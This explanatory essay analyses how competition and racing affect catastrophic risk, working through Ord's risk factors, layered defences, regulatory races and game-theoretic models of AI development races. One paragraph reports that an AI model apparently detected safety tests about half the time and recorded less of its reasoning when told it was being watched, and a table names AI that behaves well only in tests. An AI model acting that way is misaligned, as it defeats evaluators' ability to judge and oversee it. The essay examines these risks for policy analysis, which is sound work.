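Ord himself takes a middle position. People usually divide existential risk by its immediate cause, with so much from asteroids, so much from pandemics and so on. He suggests also asking how much the total would fall if some condition disappeared. A condition that raises the total is a "risk factor", even if it could never destroy humanity by itself. (Doctors treat smoking in much the same way when they ask how much illness of all kinds would disappear if nobody smoked.)

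Toby Ord's main example is war between great powers. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and guesses that it would be about a tenth lower if such a war were impossible. That reduction, about 1.7 percentage points, is far larger than the reduction from eliminating the risk from asteroids. He puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about 0.1% and its effect as a risk factor at between 0.1% and 1%.

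People can use these numbers to compare an underlying condition with a specific danger on the same scale, which they can't do with Schmachtenberger's generator functions. But the numbers can't be added up, because if war and climate change both do harm by worsening relations between states, removing one reduces how much the other contributes.

Ord calls his own idea dangerous because it could give someone who might have worked on a neglected danger a reason to do popular, general work instead. Nearly everything that people already value, including education, affects existential risk a little. Great-power war is an example of the difficulty. Thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, and reducing it seems very hard.

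How easily a risk can be reduced matters as much as its size. Suppose a budget could make great-power war 1% less likely than it is now. On Ord's figures, that would remove about 0.017 percentage points of existential risk. If the same budget could halve a specific risk of 0.1%, it would remove 0.05 points, about three times as much, although the specific risk is far smaller. The forum post *A critique of The Precipice* criticises Ord's book for putting a lot of work into the probabilities and hardly any into how easily people could reduce each risk. It also questions whether forecasts are any use more than about five years ahead. If that is right, the cost of reducing a specific risk is harder to estimate than supporters of this approach suggest, at least for dangers that have never materialised. The post favours putting more money into resilience, such as food and medicine for survivors,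 because it helps whatever the disaster turns out to be.

Rivalry can also undo what specialists have achieved. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judges that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race have raised the risk of nuclear war since his book came out.

### Three layers of defence

Specialists can combine several imperfect defences instead of relying on a perfect one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a recovery. With an engineered virus, for instance, prevention might mean secure laboratories, response might mean early detection and quarantine, and resilience might mean isolated communities with their own food.

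They write the chance of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails given that prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails given that the other two have. Halving any one of the three halves p. A planner should therefore ask which of them is cheapest to halve, and not which has the largest value. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and money spent on response does little. Deflecting asteroids and storing food are better uses for it. For most other risks the easy improvements in any one layer eventually run out, so a large enough budget should go to all three.

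Suppose there are three layers of protection, each fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent. All three then fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, or once in a thousand attempts. Three mediocre layers therefore provide very good protection without any reform of the underlying causes.

### When the barriers fail together

The formula holds even if the barriers aren't independent, but g and e might then be far above 10%, because whatever broke the first barrier may have broken the others too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between the layers. They mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes to the airport where they collided, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the runway used for take-off.

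People who want to target underlying processes can reply that competition weakens precautions in general, so several can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that competitive pressure disables all three barriers at once, and that otherwise they fail independently as before, with a 0.1% chance that all three fail. The overall chance that all three fail is then 5% + (95% × 0.1%), or about 5.1%. This is about fifty times the original 0.1%, and competitive pressure accounts for 98% of it.

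| Chance that pressure disables all three barriers | Joint failure if each otherwise fails 10% of the time | Joint failure if each otherwise fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

In the last row, specialists who make every barrier twice as reliable barely reduce the total risk. Halving the chance of the shared failure would cut it to 2.6%. Even a shared cause that occurs once in a thousand times doubles the original risk.

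The 5% is invented, however, and the reply depends on pressure disabling the barriers completely. If pressure only raised each barrier's failure rate to 50%, the joint rate would be about 0.7%. The reply also depends on all three barriers being exposed to the pressure. For example, the five firms' chemical site might have a night watch, sprinklers and a fire crew. If the firms pay for all three, a price war could lead managers to cut them all. If the town pays for the fire crew, a price war wouldn't affect the crew, and the joint failure rate would fall from 5.1% to about 0.6%, which is most of the reduction that ending the price war would bring.

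Records of near-misses could help investigators tell whether barriers share a cause of failure. In the 5% example, each barrier fails 14.5% of the time. If the failures were independent, the second barrier would fail at that same rate when the first had failed. With the shared cause, it fails in 41% of those cases, a difference that should be visible in a few dozen well-documented incidents. Investigators who looked only at each barrier's own record would cube 14.5% and expect all three barriers to fail together 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is 5.1%.

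Such a pattern would show a shared cause, but not that the cause is competition, since a flood or a careless contractor can also disable several barriers at once. To attribute the failures to competition, investigators would need to find that the barriers weaken together when rivals get closer or prices fall, and that they hold up better where a firm has no rivals.

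## The view that competition protects more than it harms

Defenders of competition expect safety barriers to hold up better where a firm has rivals. Those rivals gain by finding flaws in its products, and its customers can go elsewhere if it is careless. On this view, Schmachtenberger and Alexander describe real traps but underrate the forces that usually get people out of them. A government that suppresses competition to remove the traps might remove those forces too.

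### Many deciders or one

In March 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Rival laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and were reporting failure within about six weeks. Soviet biology lacked this check from rivals because, from 1948 until the mid-1960s, the state enforced Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics in the institutes it controlled. Geneticists abroad had continued their work, so Soviet scientists could later relearn the subject from them.

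Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies this argument to catastrophic risk, warning in *d/acc* (2025) that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He points out that several governments paid for virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic (scientists still dispute its origin), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own forces from safety rules.

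People can distrust a single controller without wanting a race. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) describes nine small online polls, spread over three platforms, that asked whether people would prefer one organisation to monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone to be delayed by ten years. A majority chose the delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were hardly a representative sample of the public, but they seem to have preferred a common rule to trusting one organisation with the lead.

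*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue in reply to Alexander, objects to his picture of a single gardener on similar grounds. It argues that people can coordinate without putting anybody in charge. One character considers the limited liability company as important an invention as the steam engine, and adds that fascist and communist despots gained power by praising cooperation. One reader replied that coordination still comes first, because it determines which technologies people build.

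Whether several decision-makers are safer than one depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose anyone who sets the rules for a new technology has a 10% chance of getting them badly wrong. A single world authority would then impose bad rules everywhere 10% of the time. If five states decided independently, all five would get the rules wrong only once in 100,000 times, but at least one would do so 41% of the time. Five states are far safer than one authority if the mistake is a bad farming policy, because the others can feed the state that fails and show it what works. They are about four times as dangerous if the mistake can let a virus escape from one country's laboratories and infect the world.

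### How much has survived

If competition forced people to sacrifice everything else they value, little of it should be left by now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through Alexander's examples and finds that the predicted ruin mostly hasn't happened. Poison doesn't keep turning up in coffee. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armed forces. (He more or less concedes the example of the US Congress.)

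*Perfect Competition* argues that real competition is much looser than the textbook kind, which requires many sellers of identical goods, buyers who know everything, and free entry and exit. A seller there who spent anything on caution that brought no reward would go under. Real sellers differ and keep some slack, meaning spare money or time. The paper also argues that societies without slack don't last, because people stop maintaining roads or raising children and the next shock brings the order down.

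He overstates how bad perfect competition would be. In standard theory it removes only the profit above what owners could earn elsewhere, so workers and customers can still do well. Correcting this strengthens his case. But he also describes an exception, which he calls "super-perfect" competition, in which producers have paid to enter a market in the hope of dominating it later and can't easily leave. His examples include ride-hailing companies and the dollar auction, where bidders keep bidding even as they lose money.

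The argument from observation is strong for harms that have had many chances to occur. Coffee companies sell billions of cups, so the rarity of poisoning is good evidence that something restrains them. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year under one theory and 0.1% under another. The chance of avoiding one for 75 years is 47% under the first theory and 93% under the second, so 75 years without nuclear war only doubles the odds in favour of the second. The evidence is weaker still for a disaster that would leave no survivors, because people can only look back on a record in which it hasn't happened.

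Mowshowitz doesn't extend the argument to artificial general intelligence. In December 2026, he wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only plan he knew of that avoided handing control to AIs, and wasn't at least as bad as doing so, was not to build superintelligent AI.

### Do governments race to the bottom?

According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, virtually all scholars who have examined the "race to the bottom" challenge the idea. It is the common expectation that governments competing for investment will keep lowering their standards to attract it. The political scientist David Vogel argues that trade often pushes standards up, which he calls the California effect. The main example, as he told Ma and Woods (2022) of NPR, is California's rules on car emissions. Los Angeles had terrible air in the 1970s, and California sought the right to set stricter limits than the rest of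 the country.

A government can refuse to admit cars that fail a strict emission standard. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell there has to redesign its cars, and building the same model for every market is then often cheaper. Once it has paid for the redesign, the manufacturer gains if its own government adopts the strict standard too, because its rivals at home lack the technology. In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cars for the strict American market, which strengthened their government's support for tighter limits across Europe.

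Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders*, tested whether exporting to countries with strict standards leads developing countries to tighten their own. Earlier studies had given mixed results, but most had looked at a country's total trade, which combines sales to strict and lax countries. Perkins and Neumayer looked only at cars and car parts, and took account of the standards in the countries that bought them. Developing countries that exported more to strict markets tended to have stricter emission standards, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. These associations may not be causal, because modernising its car industry might lead a country both to export more and to regulate more.

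The effect doesn't seem to extend to pollution control in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, studied spending on pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". A likely reason is that much of this spending concerns how factories operate. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border but can't tell from a chair whether the factory that made it filtered its smoke.

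Strict environmental rules drive some polluting production abroad, but usually not much. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in industries where pollution control costs had risen most, but for the average industry those rising costs accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals subject to tighter clean-air rules increased their foreign output by about 9%, but not especially in poor countries. A review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), concluded that the rules have small effects on trade, jobs and plant location, concentrated in a few heavily polluting or energy-intensive industries.

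An effect that is small on average can still cause serious harm in some places. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and the health of newborns within two miles of Mexican recycling plants worsened. Comparing countries' laws can also miss some of the competition between them. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) found that countries undercut each other mainly by weakening enforcement of labour laws, and much less by weakening the laws themselves.

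The research therefore gives good reason to doubt a general collapse of standards, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic risk. Laboratory safety rules govern how people work, so they resemble rules on factory smoke more than rules on car exhaust. If only 1% of dangerous laboratories moved to a country with lax rules, the average effect would be tiny, but one of them could still start a pandemic.

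### Competition and innovation

Competition may also lead to better technology, including safer technology. The best-known evidence on innovation comes from *Competition and Innovation* (2005), in which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. Innovation was highest where competition was moderate, and lower where it was very weak or very strong.

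They explain the shape by how far firms lag behind their rivals. Firms that are level innovate to get ahead, and stronger competition gives them more reason to. A firm that has fallen behind may not try to catch up if competition would then leave it with hardly any profit.

Later researchers haven't consistently found the same curve. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, reanalysed the British data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s but had no clear relationship with it afterwards. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a slightly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Economists have also studied the surge in imports from China, which increased competition abruptly. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that it led European firms to patent more, while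 Autor and colleagues (2020) found that American firms patented less.

A government can't use this work to choose a safe number of competitors. The shape of the curve varies between countries and periods. The number of patents also doesn't measure whether the inventions are safe, so a tool for making viruses more infectious could count for as much as a vaccine.

### Defensive technology without a controller

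Buterin proposes changing what people invent, an approach he calls "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). Inventors would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and would choose designs that don't require trust in a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any modern clinic could make from published instructions, and software with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

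He expects such technology to protect freedom as well as lives. People who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who may then never give up power. Small communities can look after themselves if defence is easy, as the Swiss have done with the help of their mountains. Clean air and quick vaccines strengthen the response layer described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, no matter who started a pandemic or why.

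Markets won't supply all of this by themselves. Buterin writes that pursuing profit doesn't automatically lead to the right inventions, and that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. He has spent years on ways to fund open projects that benefit everyone but earn little. Competition doesn't reliably keep power spread out either. The most popular program for running Ethereum once had a share above 70%, and the community had to make a deliberate effort to bring it below 45%. He considers a balance of power among many superintelligent AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because the strongest might improve itself so fast that the others could never catch up.

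Critics told Buterin that defences would take decades to build, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. In 2025 he proposed starting with liability and, if that wasn't enough, adding a way to pause AI. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. No one could authorise a single machine without authorising all of them, which would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armed forces.

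This is a common rule, and it would give a few institutions enormous power, but only to stop things. Buterin has since moved further in that direction. In November 2026 he argued that building data centres more slowly would probably be good because it would leave more time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks (Frances 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). A month earlier he had praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model (iProUP, *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*). He thinks restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who may use it. So even a leading advocate of decentralisation now supports limits on specific dangers and a slower pace for everyone, alongside defensive technology.

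### When customers can punish carelessness

Customers discipline a careless firm most effectively when they notice the harm soon enough for the firm to care, they know which firm caused it, and both they and the firm survive it.

This discipline can weaken quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a firm saves 2 a year by skipping a precaution, but skipping it creates a 10% chance each year of causing an accident. If customers learn of every accident immediately and know which firm caused it, they take away business worth 40. Skipping the precaution then costs the firm an average of 4 a year, so the firm keeps it. If customers hear about only half of all accidents, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the firm no longer gains by being careful. If they also blame the right firm only half the time, the penalty falls to 1. If the harm also takes ten years to appear and the firm discounts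 the future at 7% a year, the penalty falls to about 0.5.

Customers also can't punish a firm by more than it is worth, however much damage it does. If the firm is worth 40, an accident that is a thousand times worse and a hundred times rarer does ten times as much harm on average, but the expected penalty falls from 4 to 0.04. The market therefore gives a firm less and less reason to prevent an accident as it becomes rarer and more destructive, even if everyone would know at once who was to blame.

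| Danger | Visible | Quick | Attributable | Survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, for the airline's other customers |
| Climate change | Yes, by now | No | Only in part | Probably |
| Antibiotic resistance | Partly | No | Rarely | Probably |
| Escaped or engineered virus | Only after release | Yes | Often not | Uncertain |
| AI that behaves well only in tests | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
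| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not for many of those involved |

The airline industry comes close to meeting all four conditions, and competition there can reward safety. Antibiotic resistance doesn't meet them, mainly because it builds up slowly from millions of separate decisions, so no patient can tell which farm or doctor to avoid. The main difficulty with an engineered virus may be that, as Buterin points out in *My techno-optimism*, someone could release one without anybody being able to tell who made it.

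It is already hard to see how safe an advanced AI model is. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model, which could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Customers know less than the testers did, so they can hardly reward the company with the safest model. They can still punish everyday faults such as wrong answers or leaked data, but a company might fix those without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

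Better information could restore some of this discipline. For example, investigators might learn to trace a virus to the laboratory that made it, or testers might find ways to examine an AI system without it detecting the test. Nuclear war is different because the harm would be obvious, immediate and usually easy to attribute. States have strong reasons to avoid it, but if deterrence fails, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

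## How far racing reduces safety

Customers can't reward caution they can't see, so in a race to build a dangerous technology, much depends on how the rivals themselves weigh speed against safety. Economists and philosophers have modelled such races, and a few researchers have run experiments on them. Most of this work suggests that rivals take more risk than they would if they decided together. Estimates of this extra risk range from zero to most of the total risk, and the models give conflicting results on whether adding a third competitor makes a two-way race safer or more dangerous.

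### Skill, recklessness and knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

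A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number m measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if m is 0.1 and a small one if m is 10.

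Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then face the same decision and choose the same safety level s, so each wins 1/n of the time. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d.

- Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth s to it on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The cut therefore gains it d × se/m.
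- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d. This costs it d/n.

If the gain is larger than the cost, every team wants to cut further, and if it is smaller, every team wants to add precautions. They stop where se/m = 1/n, which gives

s = m/(en)

as long as this is below 1. If m is at least en, all the teams take full precautions. For two teams with e = 1 and m = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so the risk of disaster is 0%. This case lies exactly on the boundary, however. With m = 1.8, safety would be 0.9 and the risk 10%.

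Next, suppose each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability x wins if the other is less capable, which has probability x/2. A weak team expects to lose, so lowering its safety rarely makes it worse off. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its capability. (Cutting safety s by d lets a team overtake rivals up to 2d more capable, which adds d to its chance of winning. The team gains sd and loses d × x/2, which are equal when s = x/2.) The more capable of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

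Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader lowers its own safety just far enough that overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the rival, which happens at s = gap/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can take full precautions, but this happens in only a quarter of races. The average risk in the rest is 56%, so the overall risk is 42%.

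Each extra piece of knowledge about the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. A team that knows more can cut precautions when doing so helps it most, either because it is too weak to have much to lose or because its rival is close behind. The same knowledge lets a clear leader take more precautions, but there is a limit to how safe a leader can be, so this doesn't make up for the added danger in close races.

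This finding is about knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't contradict the five firms' stag hunt, in which an inspector's report on precautions made everyone safer. Even public knowledge of capabilities can be less dangerous than private knowledge when m and e are both low.

The table applies the formulas to some other cases.

| Teams, e and m | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
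|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, m = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, m = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, m = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving how much the teams mind losing roughly halves the risk in the last two columns. Merging teams usually lowers the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, at e = 0.5 and m = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

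The importance of skill (m) has an even larger effect. When two teams know each other's capabilities and e = 1, the risk falls from 67% at m = 1 to 23% at m = 4. Nobody has measured m for AI or any other technology, so these formulas are much more useful for identifying which changes would help than for estimating the danger.

### A prize for arriving first and a shared danger

In that model, all the danger comes at the moment somebody wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead spreads the danger over a period of many months and lets companies choose how fast to move through it. The period starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make their models more capable.

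The danger in any month rises with how capable the models are and how quickly their capability is growing, and falls as the companies learn more about safety. Going slowly gives safety research more time, but it also exposes people to dangerous models for longer. A catastrophe at any one of the three companies destroys all of them.

A company that takes a month longer has to wait for its profits, which costs it 0.25% of their value. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, and this costs it another 2.5%. In return, the danger falls. But the company runs only one of three equally dangerous projects, so slowing down alone brings it a third of the reduction that it would get if all three slowed down. It accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (The total hazard is the monthly hazard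 rate added up over the whole period.)

If a common rule makes all the companies slow down together, none of them loses ground and each gets the full reduction in hazard. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by as little as 0.25%, a 33rd of the reduction a racing company would require.

In Gan's main scenario, racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for the companies lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 5.8%, but it nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power. If the rule can delay the companies by at most a year, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

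A government might prefer to leave speed alone and require more spending on safety. Gan finds that this helps much less.

| Computing power for safety | Companies race | Common rule on capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When every company in the model has to spend 25% on safety, racing companies put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for serving customers. This speeds up their research, which partly undoes the safety benefit. Nothing in the model discourages this, because income from customers during the period doesn't count towards what the companies are trying to maximise. Real companies need that income, so they might undo less of the benefit.

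One company also achieves little by restraining itself alone. If only one company adopts the 0.06% limit, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding every company would achieve.

If, on the other hand, every company immediately published all it learned about making models more capable, the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No company could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three projects, so the company would bear the full danger its research added. This kind of openness removes the lead, whereas the public rankings that made teams reckless in the previous model revealed it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves,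 and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Which numbers went in and which came out

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict safety regulation come from the same example. Because the calibration treats such regulation as a 12-month pause, the 40% figure determines how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

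Gan also had to assume that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, that the prize makes up half the value at stake and that computing power doubles every six months. These assumptions determine the strength of the prize, which has to be just large enough to make companies race at the assumed speed. At that strength, a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

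The scenario therefore shows only how much a common rule would change if AI companies raced this fast and the danger were this large. It is not evidence for either assumption. The calibration fails if the fast route takes less than about 13 months or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no prize would then lead companies to choose that particular speed.

Racing differs from the common rule in two ways. It offers a prize for arriving early, and it creates an externality, since each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan removed these differences one at a time.

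| What the companies face | Reduction in hazard they demand for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the added risk explained by the prize depends on whether the prize or the externality is removed first. The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the prize first lowers the chance to 12%, so the prize appears to explain 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65%.

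The 8.3% that racing companies demand is 3 × 2.75%, where the externality accounts for the 3 and the prize for most of the 2.75%. Because the two effects multiply, neither order is the correct one, and neither effect can be said to contribute more. This is encouraging for governments, since removing either one would bring most of the benefit of removing both. A government could share out the prize or make companies pay for the danger they impose on others, and it wouldn't have to do both perfectly.

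The split also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would lower that chance to 3.8%. The prize would then account for 69% of the gap if counted first and 20% if counted second, an average of 44%.

In Gan's model, each company also chooses a single pace at the start and keeps to it, so it can't slow down on the condition that the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this kind of conditional slowing between two firms that develop a technology while a threshold for safe development rises.

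### Whether more competitors make it worse

In both models so far, a race is usually safer with fewer competitors. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that two rivals are the worst case and each additional one makes them all more careful.

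Each player in this model chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and the player more likely to win a prize, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player who is more careful than the least careful one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all end up equally reckless.

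Let N be the number of players and v the value of the prize, where the catastrophe costs each player 1. A third number, a, measures how strongly a technical advantage decides the contest. If the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe p in the safest equilibrium satisfies

p/(1 − p) = av(N − 1)/(N² + Nv)

In the table, the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe (v = 0.1). A player whose technology is 10% stronger than a rival's is 1.3 times as likely as that rival to win when a = 3, and 17 times as likely when a = 30.

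| Players | a = 3 | a = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Competition still causes all the danger, since a lone developer would take no risk. But this does not explain why the danger then falls as more developers join.

Going from two players to five gives each player more reason to take risks in two of the models and less in the third. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, a team suffers from lower safety only when it wins. Its expected loss therefore falls from a half to a fifth of the reduction in safety, while its gain stays the same. Companies in Gan's model likewise count a smaller share of the danger they add. In Polborn's model, the players are level, so any player that goes further raises the risk for all. It bears the catastrophe in full, however many others die too. Its expected loss therefore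 hardly changes with more players, but its gain falls by about a third, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the assumption that only the most reckless player determines the risk. This is reasonable if all the players' technologies share one hidden flaw, as when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but too optimistic if each laboratory can fail in its own way, because every new laboratory adds another chance of failure. In another version of Gan's model, each company adds a fixed amount of danger. Companies didn't always race harder as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in every case from one company to five.

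Polborn's result also requires that the prize be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, and that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too. As in the stag hunt, players in larger groups may find it harder to trust each other enough to reach the safest equilibrium, which could cancel the benefit of having more players.

Polborn has since helped to build a model that suggests the opposite. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or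 not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they have enough for both speed and safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many.

In Polborn's model, a worse catastrophe makes players more careful, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it has no effect on when two rivals deploy a dangerous AI. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of winning a prize and a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A player who expects the rival to deploy if they don't will deploy for any prize worth more than 20, whether the disaster would cost each player 100 or a million. The disaster would harm both players whoever caused it, so the player faces the same risk either way. A player without a rival would need a prize worth more than 120 in the first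 case and 1,000,020 in the second.

This conclusion assumes that if one side holds back, its rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If holding back gave both sides even a little more time for safety research, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan's argument therefore applies better to the last days of a race, when each side is sure that the other is about to act, than to the years before.

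The theory doesn't justify a general policy of either merging competitors or adding new ones. A regulator would need to know whether the laboratories all face the same dangers or each faces its own, and whether a new laboratory brings its own resources or takes them from the others.

### People racing for a prize

Models of racing rely on assumptions about how people respond to incentives, which experiments can test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further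 won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could still lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

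The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. People didn't choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

The rules of the game may partly explain the first failure. Even in the most dangerous version, a nine-round race where the chance of a setback can reach 90%, a player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

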